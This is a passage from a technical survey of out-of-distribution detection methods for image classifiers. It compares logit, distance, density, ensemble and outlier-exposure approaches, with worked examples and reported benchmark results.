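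so a high temperature ranks inputs by how far the top logit lies above the average logit. Ordinary MSP depends mostly on the closest rival. Take three classes and two inputs, one with logits 5, 0 and 0 and the other with logits 5, 1 and −9. MSP is higher for the first (0.987 against 0.982), because its closest rival is further behind. At $T = 1000$ the order is reversed (0.3344 against 0.3353), because the average logit of the second input is much lower.

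*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes this as bringing the softmax score back to the logit space, and *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) traces the largest-logit score to the same observation. But the temperature does not restore the overall level of the logits. For example, logits of 6 and 1 give the same softmax score as logits of 16 and 11 at every temperature. With only two classes, changing the temperature never changes how the score ranks inputs.

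The change to the pixels raises the logarithm of the score by approximately $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradients over all pixels. An input therefore gains more when small changes to its pixels have a large effect on the winning class's score. Liang and colleagues observed that ID images tend to gain more than outliers, which widens the gap between the groups. They saw this in the networks and images they tried, but there is no general reason for an outlier to have a small gradient.

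For one CIFAR-10 network, with Tiny ImageNet images shrunk to CIFAR size as outliers, ODIN reduced FPR@95 from 40.8% to 7.5%. For a second CIFAR-10 network, the reduction was from 45.6% to 25.5%. When the outliers were cropped instead of shrunk, ODIN's rates were lower, at 4.3% and 23.4%. However, Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019) found in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* that the cropped images in ODIN's public code repository have a black frame two pixels wide, which probably makes them easier to detect.

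ODIN's main difficulty is its tuning. Liang and colleagues tried ten temperatures and 21 values of $\varepsilon$, and chose the best combination separately for each outlier dataset, using 1,000 images from that dataset. As *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out, this gives each outlier dataset in a benchmark its own $\varepsilon$. A deployed system can have only one $\varepsilon$, which must be set before the outliers arrive. *Generalized ODIN* changes the search for $\varepsilon$ so that it needs no OOD data. ODIN is also slower than the logit scores, since each image takes two forward passes and a backward pass.

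### Distance to the nearest class

The logits discard much of the information in the features. A ResNet-18 has 512 features, and with ten classes the logits depend on at most ten directions in that space. Changing the features along the other 502 directions leaves every logit the same, so an airplane's features could differ greatly from those of every cat and dog along those directions without affecting MSP or the energy score.

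Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure how far the features lie from those of the training classes. They first compute the mean feature vector $\mu_k$ of each class. They then compute one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, which describes how training features spread around the mean of their own class. The score of a new input with features $h$ is

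$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_k\,(h-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_k),$$

the negative of the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean.

The inverse covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$ makes the distance relative to the usual spread of the features in each direction. Each principal direction of $\Sigma$ contributes the squared displacement along it, divided by its variance, to the squared distance. Suppose an input's features lie 3 units from the nearest class mean. If the displacement is along a direction with variance 9, the squared distance is $3^2/9 = 1$, because 3 units is one standard deviation. If it is along a direction with variance 0.25, the squared distance is $3^2/0.25 = 36$, because 3 units is six standard deviations.

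The Mahalanobis distance solves the problem with MSP in the earlier example of two classes on a line, with means −1 and 1 and standard deviation 1. At an input of 10, the exact posterior had an MSP of almost 1, but the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearer mean is $9^2 = 81$, compared with at most 1 for any input between the two means.

Lee and colleagues justify using normal distributions with a result from discriminant analysis. If the features of each class are normally distributed with a shared covariance, the exact class probabilities have the form of a softmax classifier. The converse doesn't hold, since a softmax classifier can work well on features that are far from normal, and they claim only that the features might follow such distributions. As evidence, they show that assigning each image to the nearest class mean by Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as softmax.

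The basic version needs one forward pass, the stored means and one matrix. The full version adds two steps. It changes the pixels as ODIN does, in the direction that reduces the distance, and it repeats the whole calculation for several layers of the network and combines the results in a weighted sum. Lee and colleagues report what each step contributed for a CIFAR-10 network with house numbers as the outliers:

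| Detector | FPR@95 |
| --- | --- |
| MSP | 67.5% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer only | 45.5% |
| ODIN | 13.5% |
| Mahalanobis with several layers | 8.6% |
| Mahalanobis with changed pixels | 7.7% |
| Mahalanobis with both | 3.6% |

The basic distance did much worse than ODIN, so most of the final performance came from the two additions, which are also the parts that need tuning. Lee and colleagues fit the layer weights by logistic regression on validation samples. They also offer a version that replaces the OOD examples with adversarial examples made from ID images. Techapanurak and colleagues object that this version still requires choosing how strongly to alter those images.

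### Subtracting what all classes share

The Mahalanobis distance can fail on near-OOD inputs because it sums contributions from every direction, including those in which the outliers look normal. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) examined a network trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the outliers. The outliers were further away than ID images in the 120 directions of largest variance, but the two groups had similar distances in the remaining directions, which together made up a large part of the total distance. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of about 75%, compared with 80% for MSP.

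Their relative Mahalanobis distance compares two explanations of the features. They fit one more normal distribution to all the training features regardless of class, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, and subtract the distance to it:

$$s_{\text{rel}}(x) = -\min_k\left[(h-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_k) - (h-\mu_0)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1} (h-\mu_0)\right].$$

If all classes in the earlier example have the same mean along the direction of variance 0.25, the distribution of all training features has the same mean and variance in that direction as each class. Both distances then grow by 36, and the subtraction removes the whole contribution. If the class means are spread out along the other direction, the variance there might be 9 within a class but 100 overall. An input 3 units from the nearest class mean and 5 units from the overall mean then adds $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$, so most of the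 contribution remains.

Replacing the Mahalanobis distance with the relative distance raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 outliers to 81%. In a test with genetic sequences from unseen bacteria, it raised the AUROC from 53% to 69%, slightly above the 67% that MSP reached.

The advantage can disappear with other networks. For a vision transformer pretrained on a large dataset and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the plain distance had an AUROC of 94.4% and the relative distance 93.1%. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning made most features useful for telling the classes apart, which left little for the subtraction to remove. The subtraction can also remove a useful signal. If an outlier is unusual only along a direction that all the training classes share, the two distances grow equally and the relative score does not change.

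Longer training can also make the plain distance a worse detection score. On the genetic data, its AUROC fell from 66% after 50,000 training steps to 53% after 500,000, even though the classifier's test accuracy rose from 82% to 86%. The relative distance improved along with accuracy and then stabilised.

A later approach keeps the plain distance and adjusts the covariance matrix. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports that this raised a ResNet-18's average AUROC on OpenOOD's near-OOD tests from 69% to 80%.

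### Distance to the nearest training images

A class mean is a poor summary if the class has several distinct clusters, such as cats photographed indoors and cats photographed in snow. The mean may then lie between the clusters, where there are few training images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) avoids this by comparing the input with individual training images:

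$$s_{k\text{NN}}(x) = -\left\lVert \frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert} - u_{(k)} \right\rVert,$$

where $u_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest of the training feature vectors after scaling each to length 1. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* sets the threshold from the same reference data. It computes the distance from each reference point to its own $k$-th neighbour and puts the cut-off where the desired share of those distances, say 95%, lies below it.

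The only parameter besides the threshold is $k$. With $k = 1$, a single odd training image can make all inputs near it look in-distribution. A large $k$ can give low scores to typical members of small classes. For example, if a class has 20 training images and $k$ is 50, the fiftieth neighbour of any new member belongs to another class and may be far away.

Because the vectors are scaled to length 1, the score depends only on their directions. The squared distance between two such vectors is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them, so an outlier with a very short feature vector gets the same score as an ID image whose vector points the same way. According to Pearce and colleagues, the length is often informative, so the nearest-neighbour score omits a signal that the energy score uses.

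The method also needs the training features at run time, because it searches through them for each new image. Storing them takes about 10 gigabytes at standard precision for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images and a network with 2,048 features.

No distance can separate an outlier from an ID image if both have the same features. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks and used dogs as outliers. The training task did not require features that distinguish dogs from cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

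### Changing the activations first

Some methods alter the feature vector before computing the logits, and then use the energy score as before. ReAct, from 2021, clips every activation at a ceiling $c$, replacing $h_i$ with $\min(h_i, c)$. Its users typically set $c$ at a high percentile of the activations on ID data, such as the 90th. ASH sets the smallest activations of each input to zero and, in its most common version, enlarges the rest. SCALE leaves all activations in place and multiplies them by a common factor. For the latter two the factor is

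$$e^{r}, \qquad r = \frac{\text{sum of all activations}}{\text{sum of the largest activations}},$$

where "largest" means above a chosen percentile.

All three lower the score of an input whose evidence comes from a few very large activations, compared with one whose evidence is more spread out. Suppose that a cat photograph has activations of 1, 2, 2 and 3, and an airplane has 0, 0, 1 and 7. If every activation has weight 1 in the logit for cat, both inputs get a logit of 8. With a ceiling of 3 for ReAct, and the top two activations counting as the largest for ASH and SCALE, the results are:

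| Method | Cat logit of the cat photograph | Cat logit of the airplane |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8 | 8 |
| ReAct | 8 | 4 |
| ASH | 24.8 | 21.7 |
| SCALE | 39.6 | 21.7 |

These methods need little more computation than the energy score, but they assume a particular pattern of activations. An outlier with evenly spread activations gains as much as a cat does. The ratio $r$ also makes sense only for activations that cannot be negative, such as the outputs of a ReLU. If some activations are negative, the sum over all activations can be close to zero or below it, even when the network responds strongly. Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic (2024), in *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, observe that many detectors perform worse on a different architecture. They propose scaling the logits instead, which requires no statistics of the training data.

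### Combining features and logits

Virtual-logit matching (ViM) adds a logit for an imaginary extra class and computes it from the features. It first finds the directions in which the training features vary most. For a new input it then measures $\rho(x)$, the length of the part of the feature vector that lies outside those directions. The extra logit is $\alpha\rho(x)$, where the constant $\alpha$ makes the average extra logit on training data equal to the average largest logit. The probability that softmax gives to the extra class is the degree to which the input appears OOD. Ranking inputs by it is equivalent to using the score

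$$s_{\text{ViM}}(x) = \log \sum_k e^{z_k} - \alpha\rho(x),$$

which is the energy score minus a penalty for unusual features.

If the airplane with logits 1 and 4 has an extra logit of 6, softmax gives the extra class a probability of 0.88 and dog only 0.12. The extra class is in effect a "neither" option, although the classifier was trained to recognise only cats and dogs. ViM needs the training features once, to find the directions and $\alpha$, and the user has to choose how many directions to keep.

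Combining feature-based and logit-based scores is useful if they fail on different inputs. Li and colleagues tested this with a simple hybrid, the sum of a normalised MSP and a normalised Mahalanobis score. On textures, it did better than either score alone for some networks. On iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD it had no clear advantage, and ViM did not consistently beat the simpler scores either. This is expected when the features of in-distribution and OOD inputs overlap. The logits are computed from the features, so if an image of a dog has the same features as an image of a cat, it also has the same logits, and any score that combines features and logits is the same for both.

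### Disagreement between networks

A different approach asks whether several plausible networks agree on the label. An ensemble trains $M$ networks from different random starting points, and a Bayesian method approximates a probability distribution over the weights of one network and draws $M$ versions from it. If version $m$ gives class probabilities $p_m$ and $H$ denotes entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution is spread, then

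$$H\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m\right) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m) + I.$$

The left side is the total uncertainty about the label. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty of the individual networks, usually called aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder, $I$, measures how much the networks disagree and is usually called epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose two networks classify images as cat or dog, and both assign probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 to a photograph of a cat and a dog. The total is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, all of it in the first term, and $I$ is 0. If one network is certain that an airplane is a cat and the other is certain that it is a dog, the averaged probabilities are again 0.5 and 0.5, but all of the total comes from disagreement, so $I \approx 0.69$. Using $-I$ as the detection score would accept the photograph of the cat and dog and reject the airplane. The MSP of the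 averaged probabilities is 0.5 for both images, so it can't separate them.

The $M$ networks take roughly $M$ times as much compute to train and run as one network, though a Bayesian treatment of the last layer alone takes much less. The method fails when the networks agree on a wrong label, which is quite possible since they learned from the same data. For example, all of them may have learned the features that make the airplane look like a dog.

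Li and colleagues object more generally that as the amount of ID data grows, the plausible weights narrow down to one set and the disagreement disappears. If disagreement were the right signal, no input would be OOD for a classifier with unlimited training data. They showed this effect by training a Bayesian last layer on ImageNet features to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks. With more training data, the range of plausible weights narrowed and OOD detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single ordinary network.

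The experiment supports the argument for the kind of model it used, a last layer on fixed features. Such a layer has few weights, and enough data determine all of them. A whole deep network is more flexible. Two networks could agree on every possible photograph of an airplane, dog or truck and still disagree about a bicycle, so even unlimited ID data might not remove their disagreement. But nothing ensures that the disagreement would be large on the outliers that matter. A weaker form of the objection therefore still applies, which is that the training data alone do not determine how much the networks disagree on unseen classes.

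Some ensembles are trained directly to disagree. Techapanurak and colleagues describe a method that repeatedly splits the training classes into two groups and trains one network per split to be certain about one group and uncertain about the other, which it treats as outliers. This trains every network to reject some unfamiliar classes, but the method also changes the pixels as ODIN does, so it has similar parameters to tune.

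### Modelling the density of the data

The last family of scores does not use the classifier. A generative model learns the density $p(x)$ of the training images, and the detection score is $\log p(x)$. This seems like the most direct solution, because an input from a different distribution should have low density under the training distribution.

In practice the density is often higher on the outliers. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick et al., 2018) reported that several kinds of generative model gave higher likelihoods to some unfamiliar images than to images like those they were trained on. In the best-known case, the model was trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and the unfamiliar images were house numbers. For the same pair of datasets, Liu and colleagues list AUROCs of 0.43, 0.64 and 0.67 for three likelihood-based detectors, and 0.91 for the energy score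 of an ordinary classifier. An AUROC of 0.43 means that when a random house number was compared with a random CIFAR-10 image, the house number had the higher likelihood more than half the time.

A model can make this error even when its density is exactly right, as in the earlier example of a narrow normal distribution inside a wide one. House numbers are simpler and less varied than photographs of animals and vehicles, so they may well be like the narrow distribution.

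#### The typicality reply

One reply is that the test should look for typical densities instead of high ones. In many dimensions the two are very different. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. If these were independent standard normal variables, the density would be highest at the origin, where every number is 0. Yet almost every draw would lie at a distance of about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ from the origin, because there is far more volume at that distance than close to the origin.

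A typicality test therefore rejects an input if its log density is too far from the average log density of the training data, in either direction:

$$s_{\text{typ}}(x) = -\left|\log p(x) - \overline{\log p}\right|.$$

This rejects the origin, and it would reject house numbers whose likelihood is suspiciously high.

Li and colleagues answer that this only shifts the problem to choosing a property, since a point can be typical by one measure and atypical by another. In the example above, one could measure the distance from the origin or the average of the 3,072 numbers. The average is close to 0 for nearly every draw and exactly 0 at the origin, so the origin is typical by that measure. The point where every number is 1 lies at a typical distance from the origin, about 55, but its average of 1 is about 55 standard deviations too high. The right choice of property depends on the outliers one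 wants to detect.

The density also depends on the coordinates used to record the data. If $x$ is uniform between 0 and 1, all values have the same density. Recording $x^2$ instead preserves the same information, but values near 0 now have the highest density. A better score would be the ratio of the OOD density to the ID density, which doesn't change with the coordinates, but computing it requires knowing the OOD distribution.

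#### A better model can detect worse

A better generative model does not always detect outliers better. Li and colleagues show this with a simple example in which ID data come from a normal distribution with mean 0, outliers come from one with mean 2, and both have standard deviation 1. A density model with the correct mean of 0 reaches an AUROC of 0.855. A wrong model with mean −2 reaches 0.921, because it gives lower densities to inputs further to the right, where the outliers are. This advantage depends on the outliers' location. If they were centred on −2 instead, the wrong model's AUROC would be 0.145, while the correct model's would still be 0.855.

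Li and colleagues found the same conflict in real features. The Mahalanobis score corresponds to a density model with one normal distribution per class and a shared covariance matrix. They fitted this model to the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50, then gradually replaced the covariance with the identity matrix, which turns the score into ordinary distance from the class means. As they did this, the model fitted new ID data less well, but its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose steadily. However, Lee and colleagues had found that Mahalanobis distance did better than ordinary distance for a CIFAR-10 network with Tiny ImageNet as the outliers. The identity matrix is therefore not better in general, and a good fit to the ID data did not predict which matrix would detect more outliers.

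Li and colleagues trained versions of RealNVP, a generative model that computes exact densities for the images themselves, on photographs of celebrities. With CIFAR-10 as the outliers, the worst-fitting models detected poorly, but beyond some point, better-fitting models had lower AUROCs. They also tested a diffusion transformer, a much more recent kind of image generator, trained on ImageNet. Its score was the diffusion loss, which measures how well the model removes noise from an image and is an approximation related to the likelihood. The score did reasonably well on iNaturalist but failed badly on textures. The model could often remove noise from textures accurately although it had never trained on them, presumably because nearby pixels are easy to predict in any natural image.

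Density models learn some detail that is irrelevant to the task. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, each dog breed is a hundred times rarer than each cat breed, so an accurate model will assign any dog a much lower density than any cat. This difference is useless for detecting airplanes. Li and colleagues conclude that the density model should describe only the properties that distinguish ID from OOD inputs, which again requires deciding which differences count.

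### The scores compared

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues contend that none of these scores measures the probability that an input comes from another distribution. Each measures some other quantity that may or may not go along with it:

| Score | Question it answers | What needs tuning besides the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest logit | How strong is the evidence for the best-matching class? | Nothing |
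| Energy score | How strong is the evidence for the known classes together? | Nothing, at temperature 1 |
| ODIN | How far is the top class ahead of the others, after a small change to the pixels in its favour? | Temperature and size of the change |
| Mahalanobis distance | How far are the features from the nearest class mean, relative to the usual spread? | Nothing in the basic version; size of the pixel change and layer weights in the full one |
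| Relative Mahalanobis distance | Do the features fit one class better than they fit the training data as a whole? | Nothing |
| Nearest neighbours | How similar in direction is the $k$-th closest training image? | $k$ |
| ReAct, ASH, SCALE | How strong is the evidence after clipping or rescaling the activations? | The ceiling or percentile |
| ViM | Is the evidence for the known classes large compared with the unusual part of the features? | Number of directions to keep |
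| Ensembles and Bayesian methods | Do networks that fit the training data disagree about the label? | Number of networks, or the prior and approximation |
| Density model | How high is the density of the input under a model of the training data? | The choice and training of the model |
| Typicality | Is that density close to its usual value? | The same, and the property to measure |

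## Training on example outliers and adding an unknown class

Training a classifier on cats and dogs doesn't teach it to treat airplanes differently from either, because no airplane affects the training loss. One remedy is to also train on images from outside the known classes, called auxiliary outliers. Outlier exposure trains the network to be uncertain about these images, while another method adds an extra class for them. Because auxiliary outliers change the network's weights, they need to be kept separate from the validation and test outliers.

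### The outlier exposure loss

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, add a second term to the usual training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{ID}}\big[-\log \hat p(y \mid x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{aux}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \log \hat p(k \mid x')\Big],$$

where $\hat p$ is the network's softmax output and $K$ is the number of classes. The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy on labelled ID data. The second is the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution and the output for an auxiliary outlier, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much it counts.

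The airplane with logits of 1 for cat and 4 for dog gives a second term of 1.55. The minimum is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, reached when both classes have probability 0.5. Training therefore lowers the dog logit and raises the cat logit until they are equal, which directly reduces MSP. The loss does not depend on the value at which the logits become equal, so any effect on the largest logit or the energy score is a by-product.

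One can also work out what a perfectly flexible network would learn. Let $p(x)$ be the density of the ID data, $q(x)$ the density of the auxiliary outliers, and $p(k \mid x)$ the true class probabilities. Minimising the loss separately at each input gives

$$\hat p(k \mid x) = w(x)\,p(k \mid x) + \frac{1 - w(x)}{K}, \qquad w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x) + \lambda q(x)}.$$

The output is a mixture of the true class probabilities and a uniform distribution. With ten classes, $\lambda = 0.5$ and an image that could only belong to one class, MSP is 0.98 if the image is 20 times as likely under the ID data as under the auxiliary outliers, and 0.18 if it is 20 times as likely under the outliers.

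An exact posterior can be confident where there is no data. Training on auxiliary outliers addresses this problem only in the regions those outliers cover. Where the in-distribution and outlier densities are both practically zero, the training set contains no examples, and the network's output depends on how it happens to generalise.

### The original results

Hendrycks and colleagues took trained classifiers and fine-tuned them with this loss, for ten epochs on images and two on text. They set $\lambda$ to 0.5 for images and 1 for text, using validation outliers, and chose values that had a negligible effect on classification accuracy. Unlike the authors of ODIN, they did not retune for each test set. The average AUROCs of MSP were:

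| Training data | Auxiliary outliers | Without exposure | With exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN house numbers | 80 Million Tiny Images | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet-22K | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 scenes | ImageNet-22K | 66.5% | 90.6% |
| 20 Newsgroups | Wikipedia sentences | 82.7% | 97.7% |
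| TREC questions | Wikipedia sentences | 82.1% | 99.3% |
| Film reviews (SST) | Wikipedia sentences | 61.6% | 89.3% |

These gains are much larger than those most post-hoc scores achieve over MSP, but they are averages over test sets of very different difficulty. The CIFAR-10 average includes random noise and computer-generated blobs, on which outlier exposure brought the AUROC to nearly 100%.

The method also helped a density model, PixelCNN++. Hendrycks and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10, and its likelihoods had an AUROC of only 15.8% on house numbers. They then fine-tuned it with a loss that requires each ID image to have a higher log-likelihood than an auxiliary outlier by a fixed margin, and the AUROC rose to 75.8%. This was still below the 91.8% that plain MSP reached on house numbers with a CIFAR-10 classifier.

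### A class for everything else

A cat-and-dog classifier can instead have a third output for "none of these". If the auxiliary outliers are weighted by $\lambda$ as before, the ideal probability of this extra class is $1 - w(x)$, so it depends on the same density ratio as outlier exposure does.

In principle, the extra class has the advantage of separating unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones. A cat-versus-dog network trained with outlier exposure should give an MSP of 0.5 both to an airplane and to a photograph of a cat and a dog together. With an extra class, the network can assign the airplane to that class and divide its probability for the photograph between cat and dog. Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless found that adding the class was less competitive than using outlier exposure with only the original classes.

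Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, raise three objections to a "None" class:

1. It is unclear what the class should contain. It could be all other arrays of pixels or only natural images, and these are very different collections, since almost every random array looks like noise.
2. A finite training sample has to capture the diversity of the class, whichever definition one chooses.
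3. The network needs much more capacity to represent all that diversity. Shafaei and colleagues consider this the most prohibitive problem.

They expect the difficulties to grow with input size, but grant that the approach may work on low-dimensional problems. They assume that a reliable "None" class is impractical and do not test one. They do test a related method, a binary classifier trained to separate ID data from one outlier dataset, and find that it does not work well when the test outliers come from a third dataset.

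Li and colleagues tested an extra class in a deliberately small experiment. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unknown class, and tested it on the remaining CIFAR-100 classes. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to the unknown class, but it did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups or skyscrapers.

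Li and colleagues used a language model to measure how similar the class names were, and found that the unknown class worked when a test class was close to the unknown examples. Names are an imperfect guide to images. "Mouse", for instance, may be close to "keyboard" because it can mean the computer accessory, but the CIFAR-100 images show the animal. Still, the failure is expected from the ratio $p(x)/q(x)$, because a hamster is unlikely under both sets of training images, and with so few examples the nearest thing to it is a porcupine.

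Hendrycks and colleagues varied the number of CIFAR-100 classes they used as outliers when training a CIFAR-10 classifier. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which would be about 17% for a detector that guessed at random, because one test input in six was an outlier. The area was 78.5% with ten outlier classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50, and further classes barely helped. Using only 50,000 of the 80 million tiny images as outliers also made almost no difference.

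For ordinary image benchmarks, this weakens the second and third objections, since a moderately diverse sample was enough for a large gain and the networks were of normal size. It doesn't answer the first, because a network can do well on these benchmarks without having learned a general concept of "none of these" if its auxiliary outliers prepared it for the kind of outliers in the test.

### The price in accuracy

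If a system should accept a blurred photo of a cat, its classifier needs to label the photo correctly. Li and colleagues tested whether outlier exposure interferes with this by training two ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, one in the usual way and one with outlier exposure, using images from ImageNet classes as the auxiliary outliers. Exposure improved detection on most of the datasets with unseen classes. But it lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and accuracy on images with a covariate shift fell by more than 10%.

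The covariate-shifted images were CIFAR-10 photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and compression, and images from STL-10 and CINIC-10, two collections that show the same classes. Both collections and the set of auxiliary outliers contain ImageNet photographs, so the network may have learned to treat the look of an ImageNet photograph as a sign of an outlier, even if the photograph shows a cat. This can't explain the loss on the corrupted images, which come from CIFAR-10.

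An ideal network would lose no accuracy, because mixing the class probabilities with a uniform distribution brings them closer together but doesn't change their order, so the top class stays the same. A real network only approximates this mixing. If it treats a blurred image of a cat largely as an outlier, the logits for cat and dog end up almost equal, and a small error can reverse their order.

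The negligible loss of accuracy in the original experiments is consistent with this result. Hendrycks and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by its effect on ordinary ID accuracy, which would not reveal a loss on blurred images. They also fine-tuned finished classifiers for a few epochs, whereas Li and colleagues trained with outliers for all 100 epochs. Either difference could matter, and the size of the loss probably varies a good deal with the training recipe. Anyone who uses outlier exposure should measure accuracy on covariate-shifted images before and after.

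### How closely the auxiliary outliers resemble the test outliers

Outlier exposure does very well on standard benchmarks. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) compared it with a range of detection scores and training methods. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and six common outlier datasets, outlier exposure performed best, with near-perfect results. It also did best on open-set benchmarks, where the unseen classes are mostly held out from the same dataset.

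On larger benchmarks built around ImageNet, however, this approach performed poorly, while simple scores that reflect the length of the feature vector, especially the largest logit, still did fairly well. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the approach's earlier success to partial overlap between the auxiliary and test outliers, as measured by distances between their features. They found it hard to collect auxiliary data with similar overlap for ImageNet, whose thousand classes already include much of what people photograph.

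Removing duplicates does not prevent this kind of overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues removed all CIFAR images from 80 Million Tiny Images before using the rest as auxiliary outliers, but other pictures of the same kinds of object could remain. Zhang and colleagues set a stricter rule for OpenOOD v1.5 that the auxiliary and test outliers may not share any category. They say that by breaking this rule, the first version of the benchmark "silently turned OOD detection into a trivial supervised classification problem".

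Auxiliary and test outliers can come from the same source even when their categories don't overlap. In the CIFAR-10 benchmark of OpenOOD v1.5, one set of test outliers is Tiny ImageNet, and the auxiliary outliers are photographs from other ImageNet classes. Li and colleagues used this auxiliary set and found an improvement with one clear exception, MNIST, whose handwritten digits look nothing like photographs. OpenOOD v1.5 provides no auxiliary outliers for a classifier trained on all thousand ImageNet classes.

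Some evidence also suggests that the example outliers needn't closely resemble those seen at test time. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a house-number classifier with natural photographs as example outliers, then tested it on emojis and on letters from street signs. The AUROC rose from 96.4% to 99.8% on the emojis and from 97.9% to 100% on the letters. But house numbers are a narrow set of images, so a collection of varied photographs may surround them in a way that no available collection surrounds ImageNet.

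The outliers' resemblance to the ID data also matters. In the text experiments, detection improved significantly when Hendrycks and colleagues processed the auxiliary sentences to make them more like the training text. Without this processing, a network could recognise the outliers by a superficial cue, such as formatting, and learn little else. Giving difficult outliers more weight improved detection of the hardest test outliers but made detection of noise slightly worse.

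### Synthetic outliers and random noise

Generating outliers would avoid having to collect them. The simplest way is to add noise to the training images, but Hendrycks and colleagues found that a classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting other outliers.

They also tested another group's method, which trains the classifier alongside a generative adversarial network (GAN). The GAN learns to produce images near the boundary of the training data, and the classifier learns to be uncertain about those images. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, this raised the average AUROC from 88.1% to 89.6%, and fine-tuning the same network on real outliers raised it to 97.2%. For CIFAR-100, the three figures were 67.2%, 69.3% and 77.9%. GANs in 2018 could not reliably generate larger images or text, so these results are weak evidence about outliers from a modern image generator.

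A more recent proposal trains the classifier on pure noise before it sees any real data. In *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, Cheon and Paik (2024) observe that a randomly initialised network is often confident before it has learned anything. They therefore first train it on Gaussian noise, with a new random label for each noise image. Because the labels are unrelated to the images, the network does best by giving every class the same probability. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in April 2026 as *Brain-inspired warm-up training with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, according to *AI Learns to Say “I'm Not Sure”* (2026), a press release from the researchers' institute, KAIST.

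With a cross-entropy loss, the average loss over random labels equals the second term of the outlier exposure loss. The noise stage is therefore outlier exposure with noise as the auxiliary outliers, except that it ends before the real training begins. The network cannot simply learn to tell noise from photographs during this stage, because it has not yet trained on any photographs.

In the preprint, the noise stage brought the network's confidence close to chance on CIFAR-10 and house-number images it had not been trained on. After training on CIFAR-10, these networks still gave lower confidence to house numbers than networks trained without the noise stage, and MSP had a significantly higher AUROC. The higher AUROC is the more relevant finding, because a method that lowered confidence equally on all inputs would improve calibration without improving detection.

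The evidence for detection is still thin. Cheon and Paik tested it on one pair of datasets, with outliers that plainly differ from the training classes, and used small fully connected networks that few people would use for images. They compared the method only with the same networks without the noise stage, so the results don't show how it compares with outlier exposure or the energy score. They acknowledge that they used simple tasks and small networks and did no benchmarking, but they are confident that the result will carry over to larger models.

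### Certified bounds on confidence

Low confidence on an outlier does not ensure low confidence on a slightly altered copy of it. Earlier work by Hein and colleagues showed that small changes to noise images could raise a network's confidence to 100%. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020), Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein train a network so that its confidence has a provable upper limit for every image within a small distance of a given outlier.

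Interval bound propagation gives an upper limit on the classifier's confidence when every pixel may change by at most $\varepsilon$. Each pixel then has an interval of possible values, from which one can calculate an interval for each activation, layer by layer, up to the logits. If a unit computes $2a - b + 1$, with $a$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3, its output lies between 1.5 and 2.1. In a two-class example, if the cat logit lies between 0.2 and 0.9 and the dog logit between 0.1 and 1.0, neither can exceed the other by more than 0.8, so the confidence is at most $1/(1 + e^{-0.8}) \approx 0.69$. Training reduces this upper limit on the auxiliary outliers, whereas ordinary outlier exposure only reduces the confidence on the unaltered image.

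The intervals tend to widen from layer to layer, which makes such networks hard to train and costs accuracy. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) avoids most of this cost by certifying only a separate binary network that estimates the probability $r(x)$ that an input is in-distribution. The combined output is

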